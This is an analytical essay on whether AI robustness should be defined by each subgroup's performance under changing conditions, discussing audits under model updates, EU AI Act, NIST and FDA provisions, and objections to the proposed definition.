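An update can invalidate an audit's findings even if it raises the model's average accuracy, because accuracy can rise for most patients while falling for a small group.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, propose accounting for possible updates during the audit. The model's owner tells the auditor which models it might switch to, and the auditor works out which of them would keep the audited property. The owner can then adopt any of those without a new audit. Ajarra and Basu criticise an earlier approach that required so much agreement with the audited model that it ruled out any meaningful update. They prove that their kind of audit is possible for every finite set of candidate models, but not for every infinite one.

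The main example is statistical parity, the gap between two groups in how often the model gives a positive decision. Keeping that gap constant doesn't keep the model accurate for either group. A model that flags the right 10% of each group has the same statistical parity as one that flags a random 10% of each. The framework also covers prediction error, which is closer to what the wide definition requires, but the owner still has to know its possible future models in advance.

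A simpler check uses the inequality from the section on stability. The operator runs the old and new versions on the same unlabelled X-rays and measures the share of answers that differ in each group. A group's accuracy can fall by at most that share. Suppose the audit showed that the old version was right for at least 84% of women over 65 at one hospital. If the two versions disagree on 3% of these women's X-rays, the new version is right for at least 81% of them, apart from the sampling error in the 3%, so it still meets the floor and no new labels are needed. If they disagree on 10%, the new version may be better or worse, and the group needs a new test. The check works only while the X-rays resemble those in the audit, so changing the scanner and the model version together would require new labels.

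### What the rules require

As of December 2026, the main rules in the EU and the United States all address subgroup performance in some way, but none includes it in the definition of robustness or sets a minimum that each group must reach.

| | EU AI Act | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | FDA guidance on AI devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Binding for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Voluntary | Not binding, but describes what the FDA expects from manufacturers |
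| Where subgroups appear | Data quality, instructions for use, technical documentation | Fairness, and optional accuracy results | Evidence of performance, and bias |
| Minimum for each group | None stated | None stated | No general figure |
| Changes after release | New assessment after a substantial change, unless planned in advance | Regular monitoring | Manufacturers can get planned changes authorised in advance |

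#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the Act, which covers robustness, requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". The article doesn't require results for groups of people. It addresses bias only in systems that keep learning after release, whose biased outputs could become part of their own training data.

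Other articles mention groups. Article 10 requires training and test data to have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the people or groups on whom the system will be used, and to reflect the place and setting of use. It also requires developers to look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, includes "degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons".

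Together these provisions cover most of what the audit needs: suitable data, results for each group and a duty to keep performing. However, they don't connect these requirements. A provider could report 60% accuracy for women over 65 in the instructions and comply with Article 13. The strongest argument that the provider would still be in breach comes from Article 9, on risk management, which requires the remaining risks to be acceptable. Whether 60% is acceptable would be a matter of judgement, since the Act gives no figure. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a provider who breaches these obligations can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

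None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. EU legislators amended the Act in June 2026. The changes keep the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval at the end of that month. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

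The missing standards are one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for testing robustness yet. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly bought time.

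That time could be useful for subgroups, because the standards will probably determine what Article 15 means in practice. Owotogbe and colleagues advise standards bodies to specify how to state and support a robustness claim, without imposing a single test, metric or threshold. Such a standard could require every claim to include a list of groups and a minimum performance level, and let each field choose both.

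#### NIST and the FDA

NIST's framework, first published in 2023, recommends that organisations measure performance under "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" and document how far the results generalise. It covers fairness separately, so an organisation can follow both sets of recommendations without checking whether a gap between groups widens at a new site. The same division is common in research. For example, *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classifies robustness as part of a model's internal reliability and bias as a harm that arises in use.

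The FDA comes closest to the wide definition. In draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, published in January 2025, it asks manufacturers to show how a device performs for relevant subgroups of patients as well as overall. In explaining bias, it lists care settings and input devices alongside sex and age among the parts of the population that a device may serve badly. That puts groups and conditions on the same list, much as *G* and *Q* do. The FDA also encourages manufacturers to plan for monitoring performance after release. The draft doesn't set a general floor, which makes sense for guidance that covers everything from heart monitors to cancer detection, but this leaves the decision to the review of each device.

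For updates, the FDA also accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effects they may have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The EU Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider planned and that were part of the original assessment. Both resemble the proposal by Ajarra and Basu, in which the auditor approves a set of future models in advance. For the pneumonia model, such a plan could allow a new version to replace the old one only if all 120 cells still meet the floor.

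## The argument for defining robustness this way, premise by premise

The rules in the EU and the United States keep robustness and subgroup performance apart, so anyone who wants to join them in one definition has to give a reason. A supporter of Dooley's wording could argue as follows:

1. To call a system robust is to say that people can rely on it when conditions change.
2. In responsible AI, the people who rely on a system include members of every subgroup it affects.
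3. Neither stable outputs nor a stable average ensures that the system serves each subgroup.
4. So responsible AI should define robustness by how well a system performs for each subgroup when conditions change.

The third premise has the best support, though it needs a qualification that helps the argument. The first two are only partly true, and the conclusion needs an extra premise.

### Does "robust" mean reliable?

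Standards mostly support the first premise. In a draft standard on neural networks, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC note that an existing quality model for AI classes robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability. NIST adds to its definition that a robust system should minimise potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. Everyday speech also supports the premise. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of the term, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) observe that people call a coffee machine robust if it is generally reliable.

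But robustness isn't always good. Freiesleben and Grote mention saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's answer. Some of these maps were robust to the specifics of the model, which makes them poor evidence of how any particular model works. Ecologists use "resilience" in a similarly neutral way. According to a text in the collection *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, a polluted lake can be highly resilient but still undesirable.

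The first premise is therefore not true of every use of the word "robust", but it is plausible when someone calls a whole system robust to recommend it, as is usual in responsible AI. Even then, some researchers would object to tying the word to performance. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (2025) argues that measuring robustness by accuracy lacks a theoretical justification, and proposes a measure derived from a theory of model validation instead.

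### Four parts of any robustness claim

Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as a relation with four parts. The target is what should stay stable, and the modifier is what changes. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. If *T* is the target in its starting state and $T_m$ the target after someone sets the modifier to *m*, then *T* is robust over the domain *D* with tolerance α if

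$$d(T, T_m) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \in D,$$

where *d* measures the distance between the two states. With an ordinary distance, a ten-point improvement counts as instability just as much as a ten-point loss, so a tester who cares only about losses has to measure only drops.

The wide definition, with its metric, subgroups, conditions and floor, is one way to fill in these parts:

| Part | Wide definition | Overall accuracy under blur | Bare output stability |
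| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Whether every subgroup's score is at or above the floor | Accuracy over all images | The model's answer |
| Modifier | The data or the conditions of use | Sharpness of the images | The input |
| Domain | The list of conditions *Q* | Blur up to a stated strength | Changes up to the budget τ |
| Tolerance | None | For example, a drop of five points | None |

The fit isn't perfect, because Freiesleben and Grote measure change from a starting state, while a floor is an absolute level. If the target is whether every subgroup meets the floor, a model that fails at the start and keeps failing as conditions change counts as robust, because its result hasn't changed. They partly deal with this by saying that analyzing robustness is meaningful only for a model that already works well enough under its training conditions. The wide definition applies that requirement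 to each subgroup separately.

A tester could instead limit each subgroup's drop to, for example, five percentage points. A subgroup that starts at 95% could then fall as low as 90%, and one that starts at 70% could fall as low as 65%. This limit fits Freiesleben and Grote's account better, but it gives less protection to subgroups the model already served worse.

**Overall accuracy as a special case.** The wide definition's formula applies unchanged to the robustness of overall accuracy to disturbance. The tester lists everyone as the only group in *G* and puts the disturbances in *Q*. If accuracy starts at 95% and may drop by five points, the requirement is *M*(everyone, *q*) ≥ 90% for every *q*. The wide definition therefore extends this older notion.

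Output stability alone doesn't fit this definition. If a model chooses between two answers and is right 95% of the time, reversing all its answers lowers its accuracy to 5%. The reversed answers change under exactly the same disturbances as the originals, so every measure of stability stays the same. A tester could put stability into the formula by using the share of unchanged answers as the metric *M*, but *M* would then no longer measure performance.

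Freiesleben and Grote's account covers all three columns of the table, since it allows both predictions and performance as targets. It gives good support for calling subgroup performance under shift a kind of robustness, but no support for limiting the word to that meaning.

### Who relies on the system

The second premise is true only if "the people who rely on a system" includes everyone who suffers when it fails. When police officers rely on face search software, a false match can make a suspect of someone in the custody photographs, who doesn't rely on the software. Similarly, loan applicants don't rely on a bank's model, but its errors can harm them.

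People may reasonably want different things from the same model. A hospital that wants to make as few mistakes as possible overall can rely on a high average accuracy, but a patient wants to know how well the model works for people like her. If it is right about 95% of all patients but only 70% of women over 65, the 70% figure is the better guide for a woman over 65, unless she knows something more specific about her own case.

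This reason to measure subgroups doesn't depend on any view about fairness. But it doesn't justify requiring a minimum level of performance, because she could trust the model only as far as 70% warrants. The demand that the model work acceptably for her comes from a moral commitment to everyone the system affects. Most people in responsible AI would probably accept that commitment, but an engineer testing a vibration sensor in a factory doesn't need it. The argument can therefore at most support a definition for systems that affect people.

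### When a stable average does protect subgroups

The model that calls every bird a landbird shows that stable outputs don't ensure acceptable performance. A stable average doesn't ensure it either, because accuracy can fall for one group while the average stays the same. Suppose 90% of patients belong to one group and 10% to another. After a change of scanner, accuracy rises from 90% to 91% for the first group and falls from 85% to 76% for the second. Average accuracy is 89.5% both before and after.

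The qualification concerns averages that stay stable under every possible mix of groups. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define fairness itself as this kind of stability. In their example, a model gives a positive prediction to 80% of one group and 40% of another. If the second group's share of the population is π, the overall rate of positive predictions is

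$$P(\pi) = 0.8 - 0.4\,\pi.$$

As π goes from zero to one, the rate falls from 80% to 40%, so the largest possible change is 40 points, the gap between the groups. The overall rate is the same for every mix only if that gap is zero, which fairness researchers call demographic parity. Taturyan and colleagues prove a similar result for the share of true positives that a model finds.

The same reasoning works for accuracy. For the average to stay the same whatever the mix of groups, every group must have equal accuracy, but two groups at 55% would meet that requirement. Requiring a minimum is more useful. Suppose a developer promises only that average accuracy will be at least 80% for every possible mix of groups. The worst mix contains only the worst-served group, so the promise holds only if every group reaches 80%. Making the same promise for each scanner and each hospital is equivalent to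 the wide definition.

This is probably the best argument for the definition because it needs no premise about fairness. Anyone who defines robustness as sustained average performance, including under every change in the mix of people, has already accepted a minimum level of performance for every group.

The argument is weakest where it considers every possible mix of groups. Suppose one group never makes up more than 20% of patients anywhere, and the model is correct for 95% of all other patients. Average accuracy then stays at 80% or above even if the model is correct for only 20% of that group, since 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 20 = 80. For a group that is small everywhere, only the moral premise supports requiring a minimum accuracy. But groups that are small overall are often concentrated in particular places. A disease that affects one person in 10,000 may affect nearly every patient in a specialist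 clinic, where average accuracy is then almost the same as accuracy for that group.

### From what people need to what the word means

Even with all three premises repaired, the conclusion doesn't follow without a fourth. People who rely on a system in changing conditions also need it to keep their data private, yet nobody proposes to define robustness by privacy. The missing premise could be that robustness should cover everything about a system's *performance* that affected people need when conditions change, which would include subgroup performance but not privacy.

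The extra premise is reasonable, but it is a proposal about how to use the word "robustness". Whether to accept it depends mostly on what the new usage would make easier or harder, and the main objections are about this too.

#### A moral demand in technical clothing

One objection is that the definition turns a demand for fairness into a technical term. Engineers would then decide which groups count and how much error is tolerable, and report the result as a property of the machine. Fainstein (2014), in *Resilience and Justice*, makes a similar criticism of "resilience" in urban planning, arguing that the term obscures underlying conflicts and who benefits from a policy, and that complicated models help hide them.

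Supporters can reply that using the average already involves a choice about distribution. It lets a one-point gain for 90% of people make up for a nine-point loss for the other 10%, as in the scanner example. The wide definition at least requires the tester to write down the groups and the floor, where other people can challenge them. This reply works if the lists are public. If a company only announces that its product is "robust", Fainstein's complaint applies in full.

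Two different goals can share the same mathematics, so the mathematics that fairness and robustness share is a weaker reply. Taturyan and colleagues also show that individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar predictions, is equivalent to a form of output stability. Pfohl and colleagues describe differences between subgroups with the kind of causal diagrams that other researchers use for distribution shift. But *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that one kind of distribution shift also mirrors data pruning, the selection of a small training set that lets researchers with little computing power train good models. That similarity doesn't mean that a robust model is one that takes little computing power to train.

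#### Attackers who choose their target

Security engineers object for a different reason, which is that an attacker picks individual inputs, and a score for a population is a poor guide to those. If a filter blocks 99.9% of malicious files of every type, an attacker who tries 5,000 different files can expect five to get through, and needs only one. Including attacks among the conditions helps, as with the robustness curves of Nanda and colleagues, which show how many members of a group stay correctly classified under the worst small change. But a score of 99% under attack still leaves 1% of inputs exposed, and the attacker can search for them.

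The objection is right that subgroup scores can't replace security testing, but it has less force against the definition in settings that already separate robustness from security. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the Act as covering attacks under cybersecurity and unintended causes of failure under robustness. Elsewhere, security researchers can keep the established term "adversarial robustness". Freiesleben and Grote treat it as one of several sub-types of robustness, and note that it matters a great deal for self-driving cars but hardly at all for an epidemiologist estimating the spread of a virus.

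#### A standard that nothing meets

Taken literally, "every subgroup" includes the set of people a model gets wrong, so no imperfect model could be robust. No model could sustain its performance under "every condition" either. Freiesleben and Grote cite the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results on the limits of learning, to argue that a model's performance always drops under some conditions.

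The narrow definition has the same problem. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers a model that reads handwritten digits. Suppose that whenever the model reads an image as a 2, it must also read every realistic image within some fixed distance as a 2. A picture of a 2 can be changed in tiny steps into a picture of a 3, with every picture along the way realistic. If the model reads the first picture as a 2, it must read the second as a 2, then the third, and so on until it reads the 3 as a 2. Only models that read every image as a 2, or none, meet the requirement.

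If the realistic images connect in this way, only constant classifiers, such as the bird classifier, can be perfectly stable at every realistic input. In his main theorem, Hornischer reaches a similar conclusion from four general principles about trustworthy behaviour, without assuming that the images are connected. He considers it too strong to require a fixed distance and too weak to let the distance shrink for each input. He finds a version based on probabilities more promising.

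Any usable definition of robustness needs limits, and the wide definition gets them from its finite lists and its floor. It is still strict. If a claim sets a floor of 80%, a single cell at 79% makes it false, even if that cell covers a scanner that a hospital uses twice a year. Freiesleben and Grote accept this strictness for robustness in general, and contrast it with uncertainty estimates, which give unlikely scenarios less weight. A developer who finds this too strict can make a narrower claim that leaves the scanner out.

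#### "To what, for whom?"

Perhaps no single definition of robustness is necessary. Tamponi and colleagues argue that a system can be robust in one context but not in another. On this view, people should ask what a system is robust to, and for whom, instead of whether it is robust.

Research on resilience has moved in this direction. Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001), in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, asked about the resilience "of what to what" in ecosystems and the societies that depend on them. The title of Meerow and Newell's 2016 paper, *Urban resilience for whom, what, when, where, and why?*, puts "for whom" first. In *Defining urban resilience*, Meerow, Newell and Stults (2016) proposed a definition and acknowledged that applying it means answering those questions.

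The same combination is possible here, since the four parts of the wide definition answer four questions: how well, for whom, under what conditions, and measured how. But a developer can answer the questions without meeting the definition, for example by replying "for the average user" to "for whom?" The difference between the two approaches shrinks if the developer can also choose the list of subgroups and include only two large ones. Under either approach, someone other than the developer needs to have a say in the list.

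### Two requirements instead of one

The main rival proposal leaves the word alone and asks for two things: robustness, meaning that average performance holds up when conditions change, and fairness under shift, meaning that groups get comparable performance in each condition. The last three words matter a great deal. Suppose a model gets these results:

| | First hospital | New hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
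| Majority (90% of patients) | 92% | 91% |
| Minority (10% of patients) | 90% | 65% |
| Average | 91.8% | 88.4% |
| Performance gap | 2 points | 26 points |

One team checks that average accuracy is at least 85% at both hospitals, and another checks that the gap between groups is at most five points at the first hospital. Both teams correctly report that the model passes, but it is wrong about more than a third of minority patients at the new hospital. This illustrates NIST's warning that addressing the characteristics of trustworthy AI individually won't ensure that a system is trustworthy.

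If the second team checks the gap at both hospitals, the two requirements together are stricter than a floor. The best-served group is never below the average, so the worst-served group is never below the average minus the gap. With an average of at least 85% and a gap of at most five points, every group gets at least 80%. Groups at 82% and 99% would meet an 80% floor but exceed the limit on the gap. The strictness isn't clearly an advantage, because a developer could meet the limit by making the model worse for the majority.

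A better version replaces the gap with a floor, for example by requiring an average of at least 90%, and at least 80% for every group, in every condition. Unlike the wide definition, this version would reject the earlier Model Y, which met the floor for both groups but made many more errors overall than its rival.

Having two requirements also makes failures easier to understand. A drop in the average suggests a general problem, such as a bad scanner, while a drop in one group alone is a reason to examine that group more closely. Security engineers could also keep using "robustness" as they do now. Two requirements wouldn't reduce the amount of testing, because both proposals need labelled cases from every group in every condition.

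Splitting the requirement mainly risks leaving nobody responsible for the overlap. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for estimating loan applicants' default risk that was initially fair across demographic groups. After a few months, more privileged applicants had learned to game it, and marginalised groups were getting higher interest rates. A fairness check at release would have missed this change, and a check on average accuracy might have missed it too. Freiesleben and Grote count this change as a failure of robustness.

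A single definition may also have a legal advantage, because the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust. If a harmonised standard defined robustness to include a minimum level of performance for each subgroup, providers who wanted the benefit of following the standard would have to meet that minimum. Researchers can't make this happen by changing how they use the word. The standard could also have the same effect if it made the minimum a separate requirement and required providers to test it in every condition.

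A qualified name, such as "subgroup robustness", would avoid most of the dispute. NIST has done this before, in a glossary that keeps the usual definition of robustness and adds "contextual robustness" for performance across real-world contexts and user expectations. Security engineers would keep their own terms, and a developer who claimed subgroup robustness would have to name the groups.
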